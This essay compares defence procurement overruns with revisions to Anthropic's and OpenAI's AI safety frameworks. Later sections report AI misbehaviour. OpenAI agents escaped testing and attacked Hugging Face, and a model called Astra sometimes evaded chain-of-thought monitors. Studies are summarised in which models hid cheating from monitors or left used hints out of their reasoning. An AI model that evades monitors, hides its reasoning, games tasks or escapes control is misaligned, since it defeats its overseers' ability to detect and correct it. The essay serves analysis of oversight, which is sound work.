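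The ship's estimated weight had also risen by 759 metric tons, or nearly 13 percent, by October 2024, partly because the Navy had underestimated the work of applying its technical requirements to a foreign design. In April 2024 the Navy told GAO that it was considering lowering the speed requirement as one way to deal with the weight. It had wanted the more powerful motors partly for speed, so it might have paid for a redesign and given up some of the benefit.

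It is harder to say who caused this redesign. The Congressional Research Service quotes the Navy as saying Fincantieri proposed the main differences and included them in its design before winning the contract. But by November 2024 Fincantieri had submitted five claims for extra payment, which program officials linked to government-ordered changes and major departures from the original ship. The cause affects who pays, because the contract limits what the Navy pays for ordinary overruns, while a shipbuilder can claim the cost of changes the customer orders. Each side therefore has a reason to blame the other, and an auditor needs dated records to settle the question.

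Many of the Navy's requirements may have changed very little after 2020, but its understanding of how they would affect the design did change. The program's manager said in early 2025 that people had not "truly understood what it meant to adapt a parent design". If the Navy had waited to start construction, it would still have needed much of the redesign, but its shipbuilder, Fincantieri, would not have been left waiting for drawings.

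By April 2024, the Navy expected the first frigate in 2029, about 36 months later than the contract date of April 2026. It still ordered a fifth and a sixth ship that May. On November 25, 2025, it cancelled four of the six, none of which Fincantieri had started (Wilson, 2025, *Navy announces 'strategic shift' away from Constellation frigate*). Work continued on the other two, but both remained under review. The first ship was about 12 percent complete.

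Navy Secretary John Phelan said the Navy needed to expand the fleet faster. He later added that the frigate cost 80 percent as much as a destroyer and had 60 percent of its capability. Brent Sadler of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, estimated the loss from canceling the frigate at nearly $3 billion, according to Columbia Gorge News.

### What the Navy gave up

The Navy's replacement, the FF(X), is based on a Coast Guard ship that the shipbuilder HII has built ten times. The Navy intends to make few changes to that design and to launch the first ship by 2028. Officials told the press that they had reviewed the lower-priority missions that occupy destroyers and found that a simpler ship could do them. This review is evidence about what the fleet needs, but it came when the Navy was already looking for a way out of a late program. The Congressional Research Service suggested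 that Congress ask for the formal analysis showing that the switch was the most cost-effective choice.

In November 2026, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyzes spending for Congress, estimated the price of the new ship, the FF(X). The FF(X) figures here come from a Chinese news report on that analysis, 凤凰网's *美军护卫舰项目采购量大幅增加，30年内买79艘* (2026).

| | Constellation | FF(X), first version |
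|---|---|---|
| Weight, fully loaded | Close to 8,000 tons | About 4,800 tons |
| Air defense | Can protect nearby ships | Little beyond last-ditch defense of the ship itself |
| Price per ship | $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion in Navy budgets, after a first ship at $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion on average, by CBO's estimate |

The Navy seems to be paying about as much for the FF(X) as it budgeted for the much more capable Constellation. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the FF(X), because the Constellation's budgeted prices were probably too low. Fincantieri's estimate for the first ship had already exceeded the contract's ceiling price. The FF(X)'s requirements may also change. CBO expects a second version that could add abilities or have a different main mission, and the White House called in August 2026 for a competition to design another frigate. CBO said it was unclear how the two plans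 would fit together.

The smaller ship and the smaller Block 4 may well arrive on time. A program can nearly always get back on schedule by promising less, but cost and schedule reports don't usually include the value of what was dropped. Suppose the Pentagon keeps 44 of Block 4's original 66 capabilities and still spends $16.5 billion. The 44 is a guess, and the capabilities are not equally valuable. The reported cost growth would be 56 percent, but the average cost per capability would rise 133 percent, from $161 million to $375 million.

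A new baseline can hide this difference. The F-35's acquisition cost is $89.5 billion above its 2012 baseline but $252 billion above its 2001 baseline. GAO publishes both baselines, so readers can see the whole increase. They can't make the same comparison for Block 4 without a public record of its original capabilities list and the reason for each cut.

The effects of the missing capability may appear elsewhere. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that the share of time F-35s could perform all their missions fell from 38 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 25 percent in 2025. According to Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026), Air Force officials blamed part of the latest drop on scarce parts, corrosion, and new aircraft that could not perform their missions because of software delays. Accepting unfinished aircraft had improved the delivery figures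 but lowered the readiness figures. Something similar could happen with the FF(X), because the Navy will have to send a destroyer as well if it needs to protect other ships from air attack.

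## How AI developers' safety frameworks have changed

Unlike the F-35's Block 4, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has a public, dated list of changes, with reasons for most of them. The table below sorts the changes that Anthropic itemizes in this changelog. A change counts as tighter if it requires more of the company, and as looser if it requires less or makes a threshold harder to reach. Anthropic doesn't label its changes this way, and another reader might sort several of them differently.

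| Version | In effect from | Main changes | Tighter | Looser | Clarified or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First version | – | – | – |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Overall argument replaces fixed tests; six months between full evaluations instead of three; new threshold for AI research | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | New thresholds; promise to define the next level's evaluations in advance dropped | 1 | 1 | 0 |
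| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Security standard excludes more insiders | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Complete rewrite; company plans split from industry recommendations | Not itemized | Not itemized | Not itemized |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Research threshold reworded | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Anthropic's trust can request outside review of risk reports | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons revised | 0 | 0 | 3 |
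| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Research threshold narrowed; fewer staff guaranteed the full risk report; public notice of redactions | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | | | 8 | 10 | 10 |

The totals suggest a slight loosening, but they leave out the largest revision. Anthropic's changelog describes version 3.0 as a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to a blog post, so none of that version's changes are counted. The changelog can also omit smaller changes. In May 2025 Anthropic promised to publish each new version before it took effect, but the July 2026 version allows publication on the same day, and no entry mentions this change. The totals also give equal weight to changes of very different importance, such as letting a risk report describe the company as it stood 30 days earlier and removing a group of attackers from the security standard.

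Anthropic kept the first version of its safety framework for almost 13 months, but the five versions from 3.0 to 3.4 took effect within 134 days.

### From fixed tests to an overall argument

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) relied on evaluations that the company specified in advance. Version 2.0 instead required the company to use all its evidence to argue that a model was far enough below each capability threshold.

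Anthropic first checked whether a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed. A model qualified if there had been a fourfold increase in effective compute (computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms), or if six months of improvements from further training and better ways of using the model had accumulated. If so, Anthropic did a full assessment. If it then couldn't show that the model was safely below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. This rule put the burden of proof on the company, and it is roughly how Claude Opus 4 came to have stricter safeguards in May 2025.

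Anthropic said that fixed tests might miss new dangers or trigger safeguards too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. These are good reasons, but outsiders can't judge whether an argument is strong enough as easily as they can check whether a model failed a named test. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating research, but admitted that ruling this out now took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by such models whether or not they crossed the threshold, which gave outsiders at least some of the reasoning to examine.

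The same revision changed the threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own. Under the first version, this ability would have triggered the ASL-3 protections. Anthropic turned it into a checkpoint that only prompts more testing and faster preparation. It explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the real threats were, and no longer thought the original level of ability called for ASL-3. If Anthropic was right, keeping the old rule would have meant spending resources on protections against the wrong danger.

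### Safety levels that Anthropic never finished

In the first RSP, Anthropic also promised that by the time it developed models at one safety level, it would have defined the evaluations for the next. Before building a model that needed ASL-3, for example, it would have to say how it would recognize one that needed ASL-4.

Anthropic dropped this promise on March 31, 2025, less than two months before it activated ASL-3. It argued that thresholds do not fall into neat levels, since a model can be close to a threshold for AI research and far from one for weapons. It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The argument is reasonable, but it was just as true in 2023, and Anthropic made the change shortly before the old promise would have required some difficult work.

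The policy still required Anthropic to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. For models that could substantially help a state's weapons program, the company expected to need ASL-4 protections and planned to add details in a later update. Instead, in February 2026 it removed the ASL-4 standards, which it had never clearly defined, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI.

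The change of May 14, 2025 was much smaller, an amendment to a footnote. ASL-3 security is supposed to stop attackers from stealing a model's weights. The earlier text made an exception only for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." The new text extended the exception to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic activated the standard later that month.

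Anthropic reasoned that the biological threat behind ASL-3 involved many people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights anyway. For the research threshold, it worried more about sabotage by the model itself. This reasoning may be correct, but the changelog cites no new finding about insiders, and the company made the change shortly before it had to meet the standard. Both facts suggest that the change was a retreat rather than a result of learning. However, Anthropic published the amendment and its reasoning before claiming to meet the standard, so nobody had to discover the gap later.

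### The rewrite of February 2026

Until 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time. Anthropic removed that language in version 3.0 of the policy and divided the protections for each threshold into its own plans and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not promise to follow alone.

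Anthropic gave three reasons: its evaluations had not produced clear enough evidence of danger to persuade others to act, governments had moved slowly and were prioritizing competitiveness, and some protections at the higher levels might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

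Anthropic's broader argument was that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, those others would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". It therefore changed the rule because of a forecast, before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word over any model.

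Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold. As soon as it made that declaration, it would have had to adopt very expensive protections or stop.

In return for the weaker promises, Anthropic took on new reporting duties. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risk. It also keeps a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and publicly grades its own progress. By April 2026 it had met two of these goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal study of how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards.

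Williams and Freund's view of the rewrite was "rather negative" at first but became more favorable. Their main worry was that without the promise to pause, Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the promise would have embarrassed Anthropic, and keeping it would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously. A risk report that admits to unacceptable risk but justifies the release would have much less effect. They also pointed out that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was firmer than it was, and that other companies might copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

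They still preferred the rewrite, in which Anthropic was open about its limits, to the two ways of keeping the promise. Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, or used an exception in the policy to avoid pausing, which would have encouraged it to understate the risk it was adding. But they thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for the roadmap's goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level.

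The criticism that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework" is now somewhat weaker. Version 3.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on policy changes, request external review of a risk report, and the Trust must approve the reviewers.

The rewrite did not reduce any protection Anthropic already had in place. A company can weaken its promises about future models while keeping its current models as well protected as before, and this is the hardest thing to see in the table of versions.

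### Clauses that depend on rivals

The exception that Williams and Freund mention was in the RSP from the start, and Anthropic widened it over time. OpenAI added a comparable clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025.

| Policy | Condition | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| RSP 1.0 (2023) | An extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling recklessly toward catastrophe | May loosen its restrictions |
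| RSP 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–2025) | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and creates a serious risk | May lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| RSP 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) | Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model | Must delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
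| The same | All rivals with highly capable models can make such an argument | Must match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | A rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | May adjust its safeguards, but must say so and remain more protective than the rival |

In 2025, Anthropic promised strong safeguards but reserved the right to weaken them if rivals did not keep up. By 2026, it promised moderate safeguards and committed to strengthening them if it was ahead or its rivals were careful. The two approaches could lead to the same safeguards in practice, but Anthropic previously had to justify weakening them, whereas now somebody has to show that the conditions for strengthening them apply. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether they do.

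OpenAI must meet more conditions than Anthropic did. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires it to confirm rigorously that a rival has released such a model and to judge that its own adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The second condition is weaker than it looks when several companies apply it. Suppose a reckless developer's model creates a 5 percent yearly chance of catastrophe, and four other companies would each add half a percentage point by dropping their safeguards. Each could honestly call its contribution small, but together they would raise the chance to 7 percent.

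OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its August and September 2026 posts about Astra. It paused some of its training and accepted the delay. It also released its most capable model to date during those weeks, so one company was evidently able to survive a short pause. Anthropic's argument in February, however, was about a developer that had to wait much longer.

### The automated research threshold

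Anthropic has changed the threshold for AI that does AI research more often than any other part of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It cares about this threshold because such a system could improve its successors so quickly that every other danger the policy covers would arise sooner.

From March 2025 the policy had two thresholds. A model would cross the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The upper one, AI R&D-5, required a dramatic acceleration of AI progress as a whole. Anthropic put a number on this by estimating how fast effective compute had grown between 2018 and 2024. The computation used for training had grown about 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms had contributed a factor of 2.8, and improvements made after training had contributed roughly 3:

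4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

At a rate of 35-fold a year, two years of progress is 35 × 35, or about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. A model would cross the upper threshold if it led, or was projected to lead, to a thousandfold increase in a single year.

Version 3.0 dropped the lower threshold and kept a form of the upper one, the ability to "compress" two years of progress from that period into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity, which would not necessarily double the pace of progress because experiments also need chips and time. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic meant doubling the pace of progress.

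In July, version 3.4 addressed a harder case, in which a chip shortage would have slowed AI progress to 40 percent of its normal pace, but AI researchers bring it back to 100 percent. Progress is then two and a half times as fast as it would have been without them, but the trend looks unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the trend might continue as long as the two effects cancelled out. It wanted the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

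Under the July wording, progress must be at least twice as fast as each of two baselines. One is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to the research, and the other is the fastest rate it has seen without such contributions over at least three generations of models. Automation must also be a plausible cause of much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. A model can also meet the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

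The narrower definition is weak in cases like the chip example, where the opening of new factories could suddenly end the balance and progress would then speed up with very little warning. Anthropic can partly guard against this because the threshold covers acceleration the company expects as well as what it has observed.

Anthropic used that provision four months later, on November 10, 2026, when it said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Five days earlier, METR, which had access to internal data, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic probably would not have declared the threshold met on the basis of a forecast if it had reworded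 the threshold in July to avoid crossing it.

But by then, crossing it required much less. The table compares how two possible developments would have been treated under the policies of May 2025 and July 2026.

| Development | May 2025 policy | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| A model can do an entry-level researcher's whole job, but overall progress stays at its usual pace | Crosses AI R&D-4. Anthropic needs ASL-3 security and a case that it has reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level | Does not cross the research threshold. Anthropic describes the risk of sabotage in its risk reports |
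| AI doubles the pace of progress | Crosses AI R&D-5. Anthropic needs at least ASL-4 security, to stop theft by states, and expects to need a case like the one above | Crosses the research threshold. Anthropic pursues ambitious security research, logs and analyzes its AI development, tests its models' alignment, and publishes risk reports with outside review |

The July 2026 policy still includes security against theft by state-level attackers, but as a recommendation to the industry. The May 2025 column slightly overstates the old policy's strength, because Anthropic had not worked out what ASL-4 required and could have used the exception for rivals. Still, if Anthropic had declared the upper threshold crossed under the old policy, it would have had to protect its models from such theft or explain publicly why it was lowering its standard.

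On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to be confident that its models were below the lower threshold, AI R&D-4. Two weeks later, it removed that threshold in version 3.0 of its policy. The new version added a category for sabotage by AI systems that companies rely on heavily, which covers much of the same danger and applies as soon as such sabotage is plausible. Anthropic can therefore say that it replaced a poor measure with a better one, but its duty also changed from showing that the risk was acceptable to reporting how large the risk was.

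### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI has published two numbered versions of its framework, while Anthropic has published nine. OpenAI's first version, from December 2023, called for tests of dangerous abilities at least every time a model's effective training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, another early reaction, suggests that this interval might be wiser than Anthropic's wider one if OpenAI could stick to it. It also welcomes OpenAI's plan for safety drills, in which staff would rehearse for emergencies.

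The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework includes neither the drills nor the doubling rule. OpenAI gave drills a lower priority and said it was moving to continuous attempts to defeat its own safeguards. It didn't include the removal of the doubling rule in its list of twelve key changes. The company now tests models and agents before deploying them, including every frontier model it plans to release and important agents it uses only internally.

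Rules based on compute could miss some improvements in a model, which was a good reason to stop relying on them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. However, a rule based on deployment can miss danger that arises earlier. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026 while the company was still testing them. The framework lets OpenAI pick an earlier stage for testing if it forecasts a severe risk during development, but that only helps when the forecast is right. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

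In 2025, OpenAI also began to require a report on whether a model's safeguards are adequate, in addition to the one on its abilities, and wrote specific guidelines for each threshold. But it stopped tracking persuasion as a risk, on the grounds that political manipulation did not fit its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research, partly because it could not study them fully without classified information.

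### Releasing a Critical model under the old text

The 2025 framework gave few details about models at the Critical level because OpenAI had no such model and expected to update the framework before it had one. The appendices described safeguards and security standards only for the High level. If a model reached Critical in hacking, OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had specified suitable safeguards and security standards.

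OpenAI's models improved faster than its safety framework. In February 2026, OpenAI deployed its first model rated High for hacking. On August 7, it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and on August 18 it said it would "evolve" the framework, which Constantin and others described as a rewrite. On September 1, it rated Astra Critical, making it the first model to get that rating. It released Astra two days later under the April 2025 version of the framework.

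It is unclear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. It paused only the work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements. If those requirements count as the missing Critical standard, OpenAI was free to continue. If the standard had to be a general one, written into the framework, OpenAI should have stopped all development of the model. The framework does not specify where OpenAI must set out the standard, or who decides whether it is good enough. Leadership makes the final decision on a release, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee.

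Evidence supported the release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the company's monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehavior about half as often as its predecessor. OpenAI had also required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before using it internally. But the overview also warns about one of the main safeguards, the monitors that read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting). Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling this text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI still considered the safeguards sufficient, and outsiders could not show that it was wrong because its framework has no numerical standard for "sufficiently".

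As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement framework. In late September it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out its safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, but the *Frontier Governance Framework* says the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anyone who wants to know what either company has promised now has to read two documents and work out which one applies.

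OpenAI changed its safety requirements a great deal in August and September 2026, when it introduced new isolation rules, wider monitoring and stricter conditions for training. It announced these changes in blog posts and left its framework unchanged, so its requirements look far more stable than Anthropic's when judged by version numbers.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

METR lists Google DeepMind and Meta among the twelve companies with published policies. Google DeepMind issued its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. In the February revision, it presented some protections as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on what others did. Anthropic's split of February 2026 followed an approach that Google DeepMind had taken a year earlier.

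Companies also borrow from each other's frameworks. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI credits Meta's Frontier AI Framework with helping to shape its five criteria for choosing which abilities to track, and notes that its paired reports on abilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. This partly supports the worry that a looser rule at one company will spread. Corrections can spread too, so a company that fixes a bad rule may save others from having to find the fault themselves.

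### What frequent revision costs

No developer has published how many hours its staff spend on revisions, but the writing itself is probably cheap. If ten people had worked for three weeks on each of the RSP's eight revisions, the total would be 240 person-weeks, which would cost under $3 million at $50,000 a month per person. Changing the evaluations, reports and safeguards to match must cost much more, though some of that work would have been necessary under any policy.

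Comparing results over time is a larger problem because the definitions change. In April 2025, "ASL-3 security" included protection against some sophisticated insiders, but in June it excluded all of them. Anthropic found in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its research threshold, and in November it declared a research threshold met. Because the thresholds differed, these findings don't show how much closer the models came to automating research between those dates. To measure that, Anthropic would have to apply one fixed definition in both cases, as GAO does when it reports the F-35's cost against the baselines of 2001 and 2012.

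Readers also need to see what has changed. As of the end of May 2026, Anthropic's updates page had marked-up comparisons for four of the seven revisions. The three without one were versions 2.0, 2.1 and 3.0, which include both major rewrites. Readers can compare those texts by hand, but a journalist or legislator with limited time probably won't.

The people who apply a framework can change too. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right, but a change in who does the assessments could matter more than several changes to the framework's wording.

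The more often a developer revises its safety policy, the harder it is to say that the company has broken it. Anthropic, for example, had promised to protect its models against theft by states. It withdrew that promise through the procedure its policy prescribes, so the promise was no longer in force when the company reached the relevant threshold nine months later.

### What it costs to keep a bad rule

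Keeping a faulty rule also causes problems. The first RSP set a three-month testing deadline and a safety margin that nobody could measure. A company that keeps rules like these must either break them repeatedly, which teaches its staff that the policy is optional, or spend time producing numbers it doesn't believe.

The comparison can be put simply. Let w be the monthly harm done by a faulty rule, m the number of months until the next planned revision, and c the cost of an extra revision, including the confusion it causes. An immediate change is worthwhile if

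w × m > c

Several of Anthropic's small revisions in 2026 look doubtful by this test. For example, the changes it made to some minor terms in May could have waited until July, when it was issuing a new version anyway. The April rewording of the research threshold is easier to justify, because readers of the old sentence could have disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Less than eight months later, the company announced that it had.

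OpenAI had known since April 2025 that its framework lacked a standard for Critical models, but this mattered little while no model was near that level. After one of its models first reached the High level for hacking in February 2026, the missing standard became more urgent with every improvement. OpenAI wrote its new security requirements in August, when some of its training was stopped and a Critical model was almost ready for release.

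## How early choices become hard to reverse

In April 2025 OpenAI put off writing a standard for Critical models, and by August 2026 it knew more about what that standard should contain. Waiting to write a rule lets a company learn, but it also gives customers, suppliers and engineers time to build on the company's interim practices, which makes the eventual rule harder to adopt.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would solve the problem, and recommended choosing options that are easy to correct after a mistake.

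### When a better option loses

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economist Paul David explained how a poor choice can survive after a better one appears. He argued that typists learned the QWERTY keyboard because offices had it, and offices bought it because typists knew it. Every new typist and every new machine made the layout harder to leave. David cited US Navy experiments in which typists retrained on the rival Dvorak layout became fast enough to repay the cost of retraining within ten days, but the layout never caught on. Economists call this path dependence, because the outcome depends on the order of early events as well as on which option is better.

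In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked the evidence. They found the Navy's experiments badly designed, and pointed to a 1956 government study in which retraining typists did not pay. They also argued that if a better option is worth more than the cost of switching, somebody can make money by arranging the switch, for instance by selling new machines cheaply to offices that retrain their staff. A choice that people later regret isn't an avoidable failure if it was sensible given what they knew at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis thought people rarely stay with an option they know is worse when replacing it would be worth the cost.

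Their objection has less force for safety rules, because most of the people who would gain from a better rule have no way to pay for it. The future victims of a cyberattack can't get together and offer an AI company money for stronger security. Let g be the gain from a better rule to the party that decides, and k the switching cost that the same party has to pay. It keeps the old rule if

k > g

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stronger security standard would prevent $500 million in expected harm, of which only $50 million would fall on the company adopting it. Adoption would cost the company $120 million. Everyone together would be $380 million better off, but the company would be $70 million worse off, so it keeps its current standard.

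Delay can make a choice hard to reverse even if it was easy to reverse at first. If switching systems is worth $50 million to a company, and costs $5 million today plus another $3 million for every month in which customers build on the current system, the company would be willing to switch for (50 − 5) / 3 = 15 months. Evidence that would have persuaded it to switch in month 10 won't persuade it in month 20.

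### Orders, customers and open weights

A decision is harder to reverse once work based on it is under way. The Navy, for example, cancelled only the Constellation frigates that the shipbuilder had not started. All six ships had the same troubled design, but abandoning a half-built ship wastes far more than cancelling an order.

Jobs also add to k. Closing a production line hurts one town badly but saves each taxpayer very little, so the town's representatives usually fight harder to keep the order than anyone else fights to cancel it. Managers may also want to keep a workforce together for later work. The Missile Defense Agency upgraded older interceptors partly for this reason.

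AI developers have customers who depend on particular models. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, then restored the old model for paying customers within days because so many people had complained. Business customers also have to pay to retest their own products. As an invented example, if a change to a model or its safeguards led 20,000 businesses to spend $5,000 each on retesting, it would cost them $100 million in total, even if it cost the developer almost nothing. Some of this burden would also fall on the developer through complaints and lost sales.

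In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, describes what it took to keep the company's filters against weapons misuse working. Staff had to respond to customers whose requests were wrongly refused, decide who could have an exemption, and get partners that offer Claude on other platforms to run the same filters. Everyone with an exemption and every partner has a reason to resist a stricter filter.

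With open weights, k is effectively infinite, since no amount of money will bring back the copies. Suppose that a model turns out to have a dangerous ability that does harm worth h per month. If the developer discovers it after L months and attackers would find the model useful for M months, the harm is

h × L for a model on the developer's servers

h × M for an open-weight model

If discovery takes 3 months and the model stays useful to attackers for 36, publishing the weights causes twelve times as much harm as hosting the model. This assumes that the developer of a hosted model withdraws it immediately upon discovery and that nobody has stolen the weights. The model can also stay useful for much less than 36 months if it is well behind the leading ones, because attackers will soon have something better and the old copies will add little to the danger.

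The permanence of published weights also protects careful users. A hospital that has tested a downloaded model can run that exact version for as long as it likes, and no supplier can withdraw it or raise the price. But the developer's mistakes are permanent too, which is a good reason to demand stronger evidence before publishing a highly capable model's weights, though a poor reason to object to publishing weaker ones.

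### Safeguards that rely on readable reasoning

Some early choices matter because later safeguards depend on them. Developers first had models write out a chain of thought in ordinary language because it helped the models solve hard problems, and only later began relying on it to catch misbehavior.

OpenAI monitors its models' written reasoning and also uses it to define levels of risk in its Frontier Governance Framework. A model can reach the middle tier for loss of control if it reliably evades detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. It reaches the top tier if, among other things, such monitoring can't reliably rule out evasion. If models stopped reasoning in readable text, OpenAI would have to replace the monitors and find another way to measure the risk.

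Research from 2025 gives reason to worry that models' reasoning won't stay readable. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor another that was learning to solve coding tasks. The monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalized the model for thinking about cheating, it eventually learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. A developer that trains its models to have innocent-looking thoughts could therefore make the monitor ineffective without noticing.

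*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) lists other threats to the readability of models' reasoning. Further reinforcement learning may push models toward shorthand that people can't follow, because it rewards right answers whether or not the reasoning is clear. Engineers may also adopt designs in which models reason in internal numbers and write nothing down. The paper urges developers to measure how readable their models' reasoning is and to consider the results when deciding how to train and deploy the models.

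Readable reasoning can also be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put hints in test questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 percent.

Other results are more encouraging. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, but Emmons and colleagues found in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that models have much more difficulty hiding their reasoning on tasks that require them to write it out at length. Serious attacks would probably require this. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* (2026) reports that models could seldom follow instructions about how to word their reasoning, although they followed similar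 instructions for their final answers much more often. But Astra's greater control over its written reasoning suggests that this protection is already weakening.

The usual danger with early choices is lock-in, but a good choice, such as keeping a model's reasoning readable, may be too easy to reverse. Suppose that a company spends $100 million a month running its models, and that a design with unreadable reasoning would reduce this by 30 percent. Replacing the monitors and the tests built around them would cost $200 million. The company would recover that in less than seven months, while most of the added risk would fall on other people. Returning to readable reasoning later would add $30 million a month to its running costs, and the company would also have to pay to rebuild the monitors and tests. These figures are invented, but with different ones the company would still have a steady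 financial reason to abandon readable reasoning and no financial reason to return to it.

### How a voluntary framework becomes enforceable

A law can make rules harder to abandon without prescribing them, as the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, does. It applies to frontier developers, defined as those training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and has stricter duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue. Each of these large developers must write, publish and follow a framework covering ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, security for unreleased weights, and the risks of using models inside the company.

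Before 2026, a developer that broke its own safety policy risked embarrassment. Now California's attorney general can sue a developer that fails to comply with the safety framework it published under state law. The attorney general can also sue over materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

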